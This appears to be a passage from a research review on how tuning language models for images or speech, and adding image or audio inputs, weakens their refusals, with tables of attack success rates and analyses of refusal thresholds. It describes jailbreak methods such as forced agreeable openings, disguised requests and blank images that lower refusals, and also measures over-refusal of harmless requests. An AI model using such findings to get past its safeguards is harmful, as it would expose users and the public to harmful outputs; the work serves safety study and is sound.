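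XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python process. During training, text attacks gradually succeeded more often, and the model refused fewer of these harmless requests.

WildJailbreak, in which harmful requests are disguised, for example as fiction or role play, makes up roughly nine tenths of the combined text figure. On SorryBench, where most requests are plainer, the adapted model still gave four times as many harmful answers as the original.

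The 96.2% has no baseline because the original model cannot take images, so it combines the effects of the changed weights and the new input. It may also be too high. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, counted every LLaVA-1.5 answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, and got a 96.4% success rate on MM-SafetyBench, one of the three image tests. They got lower rates when they used Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Lee and colleagues report using Llama Guard 3, yet their model also had a 96.4% attack success rate on this test.

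The training did not damage the model in general. Its average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4% both before and after. None of these tests measures how exactly the model follows instructions, a skill that got worse in several other adapted models.

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna, and the attack success rate on text rose from 11.6% to 58.7%. Their four scores for the adapted Vicuna are identical to those they list for the released LLaVA-1.5. The two may be the same model, in which case nobody had filtered its training data.

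### Original and adapted models compared

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared MiniGPT-v2 and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 with the language models they were built on. The text-only tests included AdvBench, a set of about 500 plain harmful instructions, and a harder version in which each instruction also tells the model to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement. They also included XSTest, which has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase.

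For LLaVA-1.5, they also trained versions with LoRA and versions on cleaned data. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AdvBench, attack success | With required opening | XSTest, attack success | XSTest, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, original | 3.3 | 69.4 | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, full tuning | 6.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 8.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 10.6 | 82.3 | 31.0 | 12.0 |
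| Full tuning, cleaned data | 5.8 | 73.3 | 22.5 | 16.9 |
| LoRA, cleaned data | 6.0 | 76.0 | 21.5 | 12.0 |
| Vicuna-13B, original | 0.4 | 49.8 | 5.5 | 24.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, full tuning | 2.1 | 74.2 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LoRA | 4.4 | 82.7 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Full tuning, cleaned data | 1.7 | 63.5 | 6.5 | 16.8 |
| LoRA, cleaned data | 1.0 | 63.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, original | 0.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 31.6 |
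| MiniGPT-v2, LoRA | 19.0 | 22.5 | 16.5 | 11.2 |

Every adapted model answered more harmful requests than the language model it was built from, on all three measures. Refusal rates fell much less on plain requests than on WildJailbreak. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse 53 of XSTest's 200 harmful questions, compared with 19 for Vicuna-7B.

LoRA trains far fewer weights than full tuning, but with the original data, both LoRA versions of LLaVA-1.5 were less safe than the fully tuned ones. Zong and colleagues suspected the training data, in which Llama Guard flagged 247 of 665,000 examples as harmful, including some about drug abuse and attempts to get around a chatbot's refusals. After they removed these examples, LoRA and full tuning gave similar results, and they conclude that LoRA learns more readily from a few harmful examples than full tuning does. LoRA runs also often use higher learning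 rates, which may contribute.

Cleaning the data helped but did not restore the original refusals. On plain questions, the larger LLaVA-1.5 with full tuning came close to the original, failing to refuse 13 of XSTest's harmful questions against the original's 11. But the required opening still worked on it 63.5% of the time, against 49.8% for the original.

In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) compared LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 with their original language models on 40 questions about prohibited subjects. They asked each question plainly and with four prompts written to break down refusals. Instead of searching for refusal phrases, they read all 1,800 answers and labelled them as refusals, neutral, harmful or unusable.

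All three adapted models gave more harmful answers than their originals. For LLaVA, the difference was 6 percentage points on plain questions and 27.5 points with the added prompts. With 40 questions, 6 points is only two or three answers, so the result with the added prompts is far stronger evidence. The adapted models always received an image, either a relevant photograph or a blank one, so this comparison, unlike the text-only tests, cannot show whether the changed weights or the new input caused the increase.

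### The evidence for safety layers

To locate the damage in LLaMA-2, Lee and colleagues also gave harmful questions to the original and adapted models and compared the vectors at the last position after each layer. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. Earlier research on text models had identified layers 6 to 14 as especially important for recognising and refusing harmful requests.

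These similarities are weak evidence of which layers matter. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so a change in an early layer alters the vectors in all later layers, even those whose weights are the same. A model that is about to answer will also have different internal vectors from one that is about to refuse, whatever caused the difference in behavior.

Their freezing experiment is better evidence. They repeated the second training stage several times, each time keeping a different block of layers fixed.

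| Frozen layers | Attack success, text | Accuracy on image tasks | Attack success, images | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 64.3% | 97.3% | 25.1% |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 65.1% | 98.4% | 21.3% |
| 6–14 | 41.3% | 65.2% | 91.5% | 27.4% |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 48.3% | 97.9% | 26.1% |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered attack success on text by 17 points without reducing accuracy on image tasks. Training fewer weights cannot explain this, because freezing the 17 upper layers did not help. With Vicuna, freezing the same layers lowered attack success from 58.7% to 47.6%.

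However, 41.3% is still four times the original model's rate, so most of the damage occurred even with these layers frozen. The row with no frozen layers shows 58.6%, while the main result for what appears to be the same training is 54.4%, so differences of a few points in this table may mean nothing. Lee and colleagues tried only three blocks, and a block that starts or ends elsewhere might work as well or better.

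The success rate of attacks with images fell only slightly, from 97.3% to 91.5%. Preserving more of the original weights helped mainly with text inputs, where the model had learned to refuse.

### Harmless spoken questions

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, April 2026) starts with three models that could already process speech: Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. It therefore measures the effect of further tuning a finished audio model, not the effect of first adding an audio encoder to a text model.

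The group tuned the language models with LoRA on spoken factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed, and kept the audio encoders frozen. Some training sets were random samples of the questions. For others, the group chose harmless questions that resembled harmful requests in meaning or sound. For the test, a speech synthesiser read out AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, and a classifier judged the answers. The table shows attack success on AdvBench.

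| Model | Before | Random quarter of the data | Random half | Random three quarters | Highest with chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 32.7% | 87.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 37.7% |

The 87.1% is an extreme case, from Kimi-Audio trained on a quarter of the data. With half of the data, chosen in the same way, the rate was 27.5%. On a second set of 939 harmful requests, the model that scored 87.1% scored 26.3%, up from 14.2% before tuning. Adding café noise to the same training recordings lowered the AdvBench rate to 1.0%. A result that changes this much with small changes in the data is a poor guide to what an ordinary builder should expect.

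The random samples are closer to ordinary practice. Across both sets of harmful requests, attack success rose in 15 of the 18 random-sample results and fell in the other three, all with Kimi-Audio. The harm is common, but its size is hard to predict and depends on the combination of model and data. Kimi-Audio's attack success rate on AdvBench reached 71.2% after training on chosen multiple-choice questions, while Qwen2.5-Omni's stayed below 2%. Audio Flamingo 3's rate reached 25.4% after training on chosen examples of synthetic speech in several accents, while Qwen2.5-Omni's again stayed below 2%.

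As with LLaMA-2, the models kept most of their other abilities. The group tested one heavily affected version of each model on spoken reasoning problems. Accuracy fell by 5.3 points for Kimi-Audio and 4.0 for Audio Flamingo 3, and rose by 0.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni.

### Images, sound or any further training

Training on harmless text can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded more often after LLaMA-2 and Mistral were trained on school mathematics, on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, or on code. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tuned LLaMA-2 Chat on two sets of written instructions and on LLaVA's image conversations. It used the same learning rate throughout and made one pass over each set of instructions. Tuning on one of these sets, Alpaca, reduced refusals even though the researchers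 had removed 1,902 safety-related examples from it.

The same work found that higher learning rates and smaller batches do more damage. It used batches of 128 examples for LLaVA's data, while Lee and colleagues used batches of 64 at the same learning rate. Part of the large rise they measured may come from the smaller batches and not from the images.

Researchers have not settled why harmless training has this effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations. One is that the weights of a safe model lie in a region where small changes do little harm, and training for a new task moves them out of it. Others concern the training examples, such as how similar they are to those used in safety training.

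Wang and colleagues give a simpler reason why models refuse less after visual instruction tuning. Almost every answer in the training data does what the user asked, so the model trains on thousands of examples of compliance and hardly any of refusal. The explanation doesn't depend on images, so it applies equally to training on most written instructions, mathematics problems and spoken questions.

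None of the three image studies also trained a model on the same questions and answers without the pictures, which would test this account directly. Roh and colleagues ran the corresponding test for sound, training two of their models on written transcripts of the same chosen questions. With a quarter of the data, the results on AdvBench were:

| Model | Before | Trained on recordings | Trained on transcripts |
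|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

For Audio Flamingo 3, the recordings caused the harm, since training on the same words as text made the model safer. For Qwen2.5-Omni, text did more harm than sound. The group's explanation is that Audio Flamingo 3's projector moves sound into a region far from word embeddings, where the model's refusals are weak, while Qwen2.5-Omni keeps sound and text closer together. This remains a guess because it rests on only two models, which also differ in their original training and LoRA settings.

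Further training is therefore the more general cause, and images or sound can add to its effect in some models. It is unknown how much of LLaMA-2's rise from 10.4% to 54.4% would have happened without pictures.

### Lost judgement or a moved threshold

Most adapted models refused fewer harmless requests as well as fewer harmful ones. Signal detection theory can separate a moved refusal threshold from lost judgement. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, use it to study what images do to refusals, and their formulas work equally well for changes in the weights. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. The separation $d'$ and the refusal threshold $c$ are

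$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher $d'$ means the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better, and a higher $c$ means it refuses less overall.

Vicuna-7B refused 90.5% of XSTest's harmful questions and 26.0% of the harmless ones in Zong and colleagues' tests. These shares become 1.31 and −0.64, so $d'$ is 1.95 and $c$ is −0.33. The same calculation for all three pairs gives:

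| Original and adapted model | Separation before | Separation after | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.95 | 1.98 | −0.33 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna-13B, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.28 | 2.33 | −0.46 | −0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MiniGPT-v2 | 2.36 | 2.19 | −0.70 | 0.12 |

The separation hardly changed, while the threshold moved towards answering in every pair. With LoRA and the original data, the separation fell to 1.67 for the smaller LLaVA and 2.14 for the larger one, but with only 450 questions these drops could be due to chance. On plain questions, these models seem to distinguish what to refuse from what to answer about as well as before, but to answer more often.

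A moved threshold explains the results on disguised requests less well. If the shift of about 0.7 that LLaVA-1.5-7B shows on XSTest also applied to the text tests of Lee and colleagues, attack success would rise from Vicuna's 11.6% to about 31%, but they measured 58.7%. The estimate is rough, because it counts every answer that is not a successful attack as a refusal, and the two groups judged answers differently. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that tuning also made the model worse at recognising disguised harmful requests.

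The reported refusal rates for harmless requests are too inconsistent to settle the matter. Lee and colleagues found that Vicuna's rate barely changed after adaptation, from 27.3% to 25.3%, which would point to lost judgement. Zong and colleagues found a fall from 26.0% to 8.8% for the same pair of models, and Wang and colleagues measured 8.0% for the adapted one. Results also differ for the original LLaMA-2 Chat. Lee and colleagues found that it refused 68.0% of XSTest's harmless requests, while Zong and colleagues found 31.6%. Different instructions to the model or different ways of counting refusals might explain this.

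Wang and colleagues used further training to test whether LLaVA-1.5-7B had lost its ability to recognise harmful requests. They tuned it on 5,000 ordinary examples and 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, and replaced the answers to the medical questions with a short refusal. Nothing in this data indicated which requests are harmful. If the model had lost that ability, it should have refused at most about 29% of all requests, the share of refusals in the data. Instead, attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell from 96.4% to 5.6%, while the model still answered 90.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety is "not lost but rather obscured".

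This is good evidence that the model retains some judgement, but it does not rule out that the model learned to refuse inputs that look unusual. MM-SafetyBench's requests have a distinctive form, often with a key phrase printed below a picture, and Wang and colleagues did not test harmless requests in the same form. On plain text, which lacks that form, refusals of harmful questions rose only from 75.5% to 82.0%.

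Roh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for sound, that the tuned models still recognise harm but no longer refuse. They computed a refusal direction in each layer from the original model's vectors $h_x$ at the end of each request $x$:

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h_x - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} h_x$$

Here $R$ contains the requests that the model refused and $C$ those that it answered. The more a vector points along $r$, the stronger the signal to refuse. In Audio Flamingo 3, the average signal near the last layer fell from about 186 to 34 after training on a quarter of the recordings, and to 8 after training on three quarters. Training on transcripts of the same quarter left the signal almost unchanged, which is consistent with the attack success rates.

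The measurement is less reliable for Qwen2.5-Omni because the original model answered only one of the 520 requests, so one side of the comparison has a single example. The signal fell from about 310 to 37 after training on recordings and to 42 after training on transcripts, although the transcripts led to more harmful answers.

A weaker refusal signal does not by itself prove that the language model can still recognise harmful requests. The frozen encoder supplies the same vectors as before, but the language model's changed weights may no longer identify harm from them. The group did not measure recognition separately. Their best evidence that it survived is that a written instruction to refuse harmful requests cut attack success on AdvBench to below 1% in all three models. A model that could not recognise harm could achieve this only by refusing nearly everything, and the group did not report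 how the models handled harmless requests under the same instruction.

### Newer models

The language models in the image studies date from 2023 and early 2024, and several had little safety training to lose. Newer vision-language models often refuse more when they receive text alone. Zhang and colleagues sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding ones to 17 released models. The table shows some of their results for requests sent without an image and with the models' optional reasoning turned off. The LLaVA-1.5 in the table is the version that Zong and colleagues trained on cleaned data.

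| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned data | 61.8% | 20.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% | 4.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.6% | 81.4% |

Gemma 3 does better than LLaVA-1.5 on both measures. Qwen3.8 refuses almost every harmful request but also most of the harmless ones. These figures are for finished models, whose developers may have added safety training after visual tuning. Zhang and colleagues did not test the original language models, so the table doesn't show whether visual tuning itself weakened refusals.

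Someone who tunes a current released model on LLaVA's data would not have the benefit of a developer's final safety training. The closest recent evidence comes from the audio study, whose three models date from 2025. Attacks on these models rarely succeeded at first, but tuning on most of the random samples of harmless questions made them succeed more often.

Training on written reasoning may weaken refusals less. When Roh and colleagues tuned Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on answers that included reasoning steps, attack success on AdvBench rose by less than one percentage point. In one example, Qwen2.5-Omni began to comply with a harmful request and then corrected itself while reasoning. The recordings also came from a different source, so the reasoning may not explain the small increase. A fair test would compare models trained on the same questions with and without the reasoning steps.

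## Refusals when the weights stay the same and the input changes

Freezing a language model's weights preserves its refusals of text-only requests, but not necessarily its refusals of requests that arrive with an image or as speech. For a text-only request with word embeddings $x$, the model computes $f(x)$. When an image is added, it computes $f(H, x)$, where $H$ is the sequence of image tokens. Safety training on text used only sequences of word embeddings, so whether the refusals carry over to sequences with image tokens depends on how well that training generalises.

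Image tokens can be very unlike anything in the text training. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* compares the average image token in GLM-5.2 with the average text token. Their cosine similarity was 0.02 at the input, almost a right angle, and rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by the last layer. The early layers therefore work on unfamiliar vectors, while the later ones receive vectors closer to text.

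The image tokens affect, through self-attention, the vector at the last position of the input, which the model uses to compute the first word of its answer. A modest change to that vector can be enough to replace "I'm sorry" with "Sure". People can design images to weaken refusals, but ordinary photographs and blank images also affect refusals.

### The representation-shift account

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024; not the Liu of the LLaVA project) proposed that an image moves the model's internal vectors out of the region where it learned to refuse. They tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a similar system, ShareGPT4V, all built on Vicuna. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests, each with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need in order to answer. The table shows the percentage of answers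 that Llama-3.1-8B judged unsafe.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Request with a written caption | 5.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Request with the original picture | 61.5 | 31.8 | 57.1 |
| Request with a blank image | 56.9 | 38.5 | 52.4 |
| Request with a noisy picture | 57.2 | 32.9 | 55.3 |

A blank image raised the rate of unsafe answers about as much as the original picture did, so the picture's content hardly mattered. The weights are the same within each column, so they cannot explain the differences between rows. However, the text-only figures describe Vicuna after LLaVA's developers had tuned it, not the original model. The gap was smaller on a second set of 330 prompts, which people had written to get past refusals. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of these prompts without an image and 23.9% with a blank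 one.

When Liu and colleagues plotted the vectors at the last input position, requests with and without images formed separate clusters. This is weak evidence for their explanation, since requests in two languages or on two topics might also form separate clusters without any effect on refusals. Moving the vectors back towards the text cluster restored many refusals, which is better evidence that the shift affects refusals.

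Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, measured the shift request by request. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, the shift is

$$\Delta h(x) = h_\ell(\text{image}, x) - h_\ell(x)$$

Yin and colleagues tested five models at three layers each. In all 15 combinations, every request's shift had a positive cosine with the average shift. In the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cosine averaged 0.68, while random directions would give about 0.01. Harmless images and images from attacks on refusals moved the vectors in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.95 in that layer and at least 0.75 in all the models and layers tested, but the attack images moved them further. They conclude that the direction mostly reflects the presence of an image.

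Their results also show how much the measured loss of refusals depends on the scoring. The models had refused all the requests as text. With attack images, the measured refusal rate was 11% to 32% when the group looked for refusal phrases at the start of the answer. It was 81% to 95% when a language model judged the answers, because it also counted evasive replies as refusals.

### Does the refusal mechanism survive?

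Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, asked whether the models lose the ability to refuse when an image is present or merely fail to use it. They took 972 requests from MM-SafetyBench, each in a text version and a version with an image. From the text versions they computed a unit vector $\hat d$ that points from the average harmless request to the average refused harmful request. The position of any request along this line is

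$$s(x) = \big(e(x) - \mu\big) \cdot \hat d$$

where $e(x)$ is the request's vector at the last input position in one chosen layer and $\mu$ is the average vector for harmless requests. The request lies inside the refusal boundary if $s(x)$ exceeds a value $\tau$. To find $\tau$, the group pushed the vectors of 20 harmless requests along $\hat d$ until the model refused each one, and took the median distance.

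| Model | Refused, text | Refused, with image | Inside boundary, text | Inside boundary, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.2% | 49.3% | 89.0% | 51.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, which are not released models, also refused less with images, by 26 and 22 points.

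The Llama 3.2 Vision row is the most informative one for frozen models. Adding vision left the model's behaviour on plain text unchanged, including its refusals, but its refusal rate fell by 27 points with images. Freezing a language model's weights therefore does not preserve its refusals on image requests. The new cross-attention layers run whenever there is an image, so they may have contributed to the drop, and a projector on a frozen model might cause a larger or smaller one.

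*MMALIGNER* then pushed the vectors of 50 harmless image requests per model by the distance $\tau$. The models refused 68% to 92% of these requests after a push towards refusal, and at most 18% after an equal push in the opposite direction or sideways. The paper concludes that the refusal mechanism remains intact and that most harmful requests with images fall short of the boundary.

The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion, since the models can clearly still refuse with an image present. It provides less evidence about whether they still recognise harm, because the push made them refuse harmless requests. The shares inside the boundary don't settle this either, because the group set $\tau$ separately for text and image requests, at the point where refusals begin. The shares should therefore roughly follow the refusal rates whatever the cause.

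The models mostly understood what the user wanted in the image versions, which counts against misunderstanding as an explanation for the difference in refusals. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compared the paired requests, and both rated at least 97% of the pairs as having the same intent. Between 83% and 98% of the answers that were not refusals addressed the harmful request at least in part. However, a model can understand a request without classifying it as harmful. MM-SafetyBench also moves part of each request from the text into the picture, so the wording changes along with the type of input. Attaching a blank image to an unchanged request avoids this problem.

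### A blank image and the refusal threshold

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on 17 released models. They attached a white image, 1,024 by 768 pixels, to their 655 harmful requests and 1,319 risky-sounding but harmless ones, none of which mentions an image. Five of the models have optional reasoning, which they tested on and off, making 22 settings in total. Gemma-4-31B judged whether each answer was a refusal.

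The group defines the shift that the image causes in the refusal threshold $c$ as

$$\Delta = -(c_{\text{image}} - c_{\text{text}})$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model refuses more with the image. The calculation adds 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each number of requests, so that $z$ stays finite when a model refuses all or none of the requests.

The largest fall in refusals of harmful requests came from the LLaVA-1.5-7B that Zong and colleagues had trained on cleaned data, known as the Clean version. With text alone it refused 61.8% of harmful requests and 20.9% of harmless ones. The function $z$ turns these shares into 0.30 and −0.81, and the threshold is minus half their sum:

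$$c_{\text{text}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 - 0.81) \approx 0.25$$

With the blank image it refused 29.3% and 4.8%, which become −0.54 and −1.66:

$$c_{\text{image}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.54 - 1.66) = 1.10$$

The shift is therefore −(1.10 − 0.25) = −0.85. The separation $d'$ was 1.11 without the blank image and 1.12 with it. By this measure, the blank image made the model much more willing to answer both kinds of request, but no worse at telling them apart.

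The blank image clearly shifted the threshold (the 95% interval excluded zero) in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. The table shows refusal rates in percent for 10 of the 22 settings.

| Setting | Shift | Harmful, text | Harmful, blank image | Harmless, text | Harmless, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | +0.76 | 71.0 | 89.2 | 5.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | +0.73 | 90.1 | 96.8 | 40.0 | 74.1 |
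| Gemma-3-12B | +0.69 | 76.9 | 92.5 | 4.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +0.52 | 96.9 | 98.5 | 50.3 | 77.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mixed | +0.48 | 87.2 | 95.4 | 56.8 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | −0.12 (not clear) | 98.6 | 98.9 | 81.4 | 71.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | −0.29 | 48.2 | 23.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.54 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 50.8 | 27.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean | −0.85 | 61.8 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 4.8 |
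| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | −0.95 | 90.7 | 71.0 | 22.9 | 3.0 |

In all 14 settings where the image clearly changed refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, the two changed in the same direction. A shift in the refusal threshold could explain this, but it does not explain why separation clearly fell in eight settings and rose in three. With the image, Pixtral refused half as many harmful requests but about as many harmless ones as before, so it became worse at distinguishing the two, and its separation fell by 0.75.

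The results do not depend much on the judge. A second judge, Llama-3-70B, agreed with the first on 95.3% of 85,927 answers and found clear shifts in 18 settings. But the group did not check whether the answers to harmful requests contained anything harmful. The 32.5-point fall in the Clean LLaVA's refusal rate is therefore an upper limit on the increase in harmful answers.

### Any image has the effect

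Replacing the blank image with a photograph made little difference. Across the 22 settings, the shift produced by one photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift produced by the blank image. With twenty different photographs spread across the requests, the correlation was 0.93. The size and number of images sometimes changed how far the threshold moved, but never reversed a clear shift. In most models that accept smaller images, a small image had nearly the full effect.

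Any image also makes the input longer, so Zhang and colleagues tested neutral filler text with as many tokens as the image. They scored this test for 15 of the settings that showed a clear shift. In 11 of them, the filler had much less effect than the image or moved the threshold in the opposite direction. In the other four, including Gemma 3, the filler moved the threshold about as far as the image did or further, so length alone might explain those shifts.

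The group does not explain why some models become stricter and others looser. Judging from two pairs of models, differences in training seem to decide the direction. The Mixed version of LLaVA-1.5 has the same design as the Clean one, but its training also included image-based safety examples. The blank image made Mixed stricter and Clean looser. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking are the same size, and they also moved in opposite directions. A model that has learned to refuse certain requests with pictures may become more likely to refuse when given any picture.

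These results limit the representation-shift account, because images move the internal vectors but not always away from refusal. The earlier work gave the impression that adding an image always weakens refusals because it concentrated on harmful requests and on models, such as LLaVA-1.5, that refuse less often when an image is added.

Further tests included 19 settings in which the image came after the request. Because a language model processes its input from left to right, the image could not change the vectors for the words of the request. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of these settings, so the image must act through later positions, such as the markers that close the user's message and open the answer.

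The group also prevented all positions after the image from attending to it. MiMo-VL with reasoning off had refused 93.9% of harmful requests as text and 67.9% with the image. Blocking attention to the image raised the latter rate to 96.0%. For the Clean LLaVA, whose image comes before the request, blocking raised the rate from 29.2% to 55.0%, compared with 61.1% for text.

In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the researchers calculated the average change that the blank image makes to the vector at the last input position, then added that change to text-only requests. The model refused 65 of 100 harmless requests, up from 44. Adding a random change of the same size produced 39 refusals. The image itself had raised refusals to 81, so the change at this one position accounts for about half of the image's effect in this model.

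For most of the 17 models, developers tuned the language model's weights for images. The comparison still isolates the effect of the input, because each model has the same weights with and without the image. But this tuning may have changed how the models respond to images, so a frozen model with a small projector may not show shifts of the same size or direction.

### Text or image as the deciding factor

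Li and colleagues tested ten models and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". They tested 472 harmful subjects with eight image conditions, including no image and a blank one, and three kinds of written request. In half the models, openly harmful text nearly always led to a refusal, whatever the image. When the text was an unrelated harmless question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time even with a harmful image, and all ten refused less than 7% of the time without an image.

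They also searched for individual neurons whose activity drives refusal. They found between 48 and 130 in each model for harmful text, and at most nine for harmful images. In most models, the harmful-text neurons also contributed to refusals when only the image was harmful. This supports the view that refusals in these systems rely mainly on a mechanism that responds to text.

Zhang and colleagues say the conclusion about the text query is incorrect. But both groups got similar results on harmful requests for the five models they both tested in comparable settings. Each cell shows the refusal rate with text alone and then with a blank image.

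| Model | Harmful, Li and colleagues | Harmful, Zhang and colleagues | Risky-sounding but harmless, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 → 95.6 | 90.1 → 96.8 | 40.0 → 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 → 98.5 | 96.9 → 98.5 | 50.3 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 → 97.0 | 97.1 → 97.9 | 40.6 → 42.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 → 91.2 | 95.4 → 89.6 | 31.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 → 98.3 | 99.2 → 99.1 | 87.4 → 83.9 |

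The main difference is the choice of requests. Li and colleagues selected harmful subjects that models consistently refuse as text, and acknowledge that their conclusion applies only to such cases. Their harmless questions came from a general collection, and models almost never refuse them. Shifting the refusal threshold has little effect on refusal rates that are already near 0% or 100%. If an image shifts the threshold by 0.5 towards refusal, a refusal rate of 97% rises only to 99%, but a rate of 50% rises to 69%. Many models refuse the risky-sounding harmless requests at rates in this middle range, and the blank image changed those rates by up to 34 percentage points.

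The image can also change refusal rates in the first group's data. A harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate for harmful text from 90.7% to 76.9%, and raised Qwen3-VL-32B's refusal rate for unrelated harmless questions from 1.1% to 24.8%.

The text has the larger effect when a request is plainly harmful or plainly harmless. Switching from harmful to harmless text cuts Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals from 97% to 2%, and no blank image has nearly as large an effect, so "primarily" is justified for these requests. But the claim is misleading for borderline requests and for models with weaker refusals, such as the Clean LLaVA, where a text-only test can miss a large rise or fall in refusals.

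### Spoken requests

The same reasoning applies to speech, except that audio tokens replace the words of the request instead of accompanying them. The model has to recognise a harmful request from these tokens and connect it with the refusals it learned from text. *VoiceBench* (2024) tests this by giving voice assistants the same harmful requests as text and as speech and comparing how often they refuse.

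Cuervo and colleagues measured misalignment with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let $D$ be this divergence between the frozen language model's probabilities for its first word after the transcript and after the recording. The probability that the answer opens with a refusal can differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ between the two inputs, or 10 percentage points if $D$ is 0.02. An adapter that matches speech to text closely will therefore preserve the openings of most refusals. But $D$ may be small for the audiobooks used in training and large for harmful requests, which audiobooks rarely contain.

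Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, asked whether spoken refusals depend on the audio components or on the language model that a system inherits. A speech synthesiser read out 588 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart to each. They measured a model's leaning towards refusal from the scores $u_t$ that it gives to possible first words:

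$$G = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{u_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{u_t}$$

$R$ contains refusal openings such as "Sorry", and $C$ contains compliant openings such as "Sure". Qwen2.5-Omni had an average $G$ of 6.85 on harmful requests, which corresponds to refusal openings being over 900 times as likely as compliant ones.

They then disturbed a signal linked to refusal at different points in each model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, disturbing it in layer 16 of the language model lowered $G$ by 7.10, while disturbing it at the projector lowered $G$ by 0.013. In all five models they examined, disturbing the signal in the language model's middle or later layers had far more effect than disturbing it at the tested point where audio enters. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the signal computed from written requests worked almost as well on speech as the one computed from recordings, so refusals of spoken and written requests seem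 to share much of the same mechanism.

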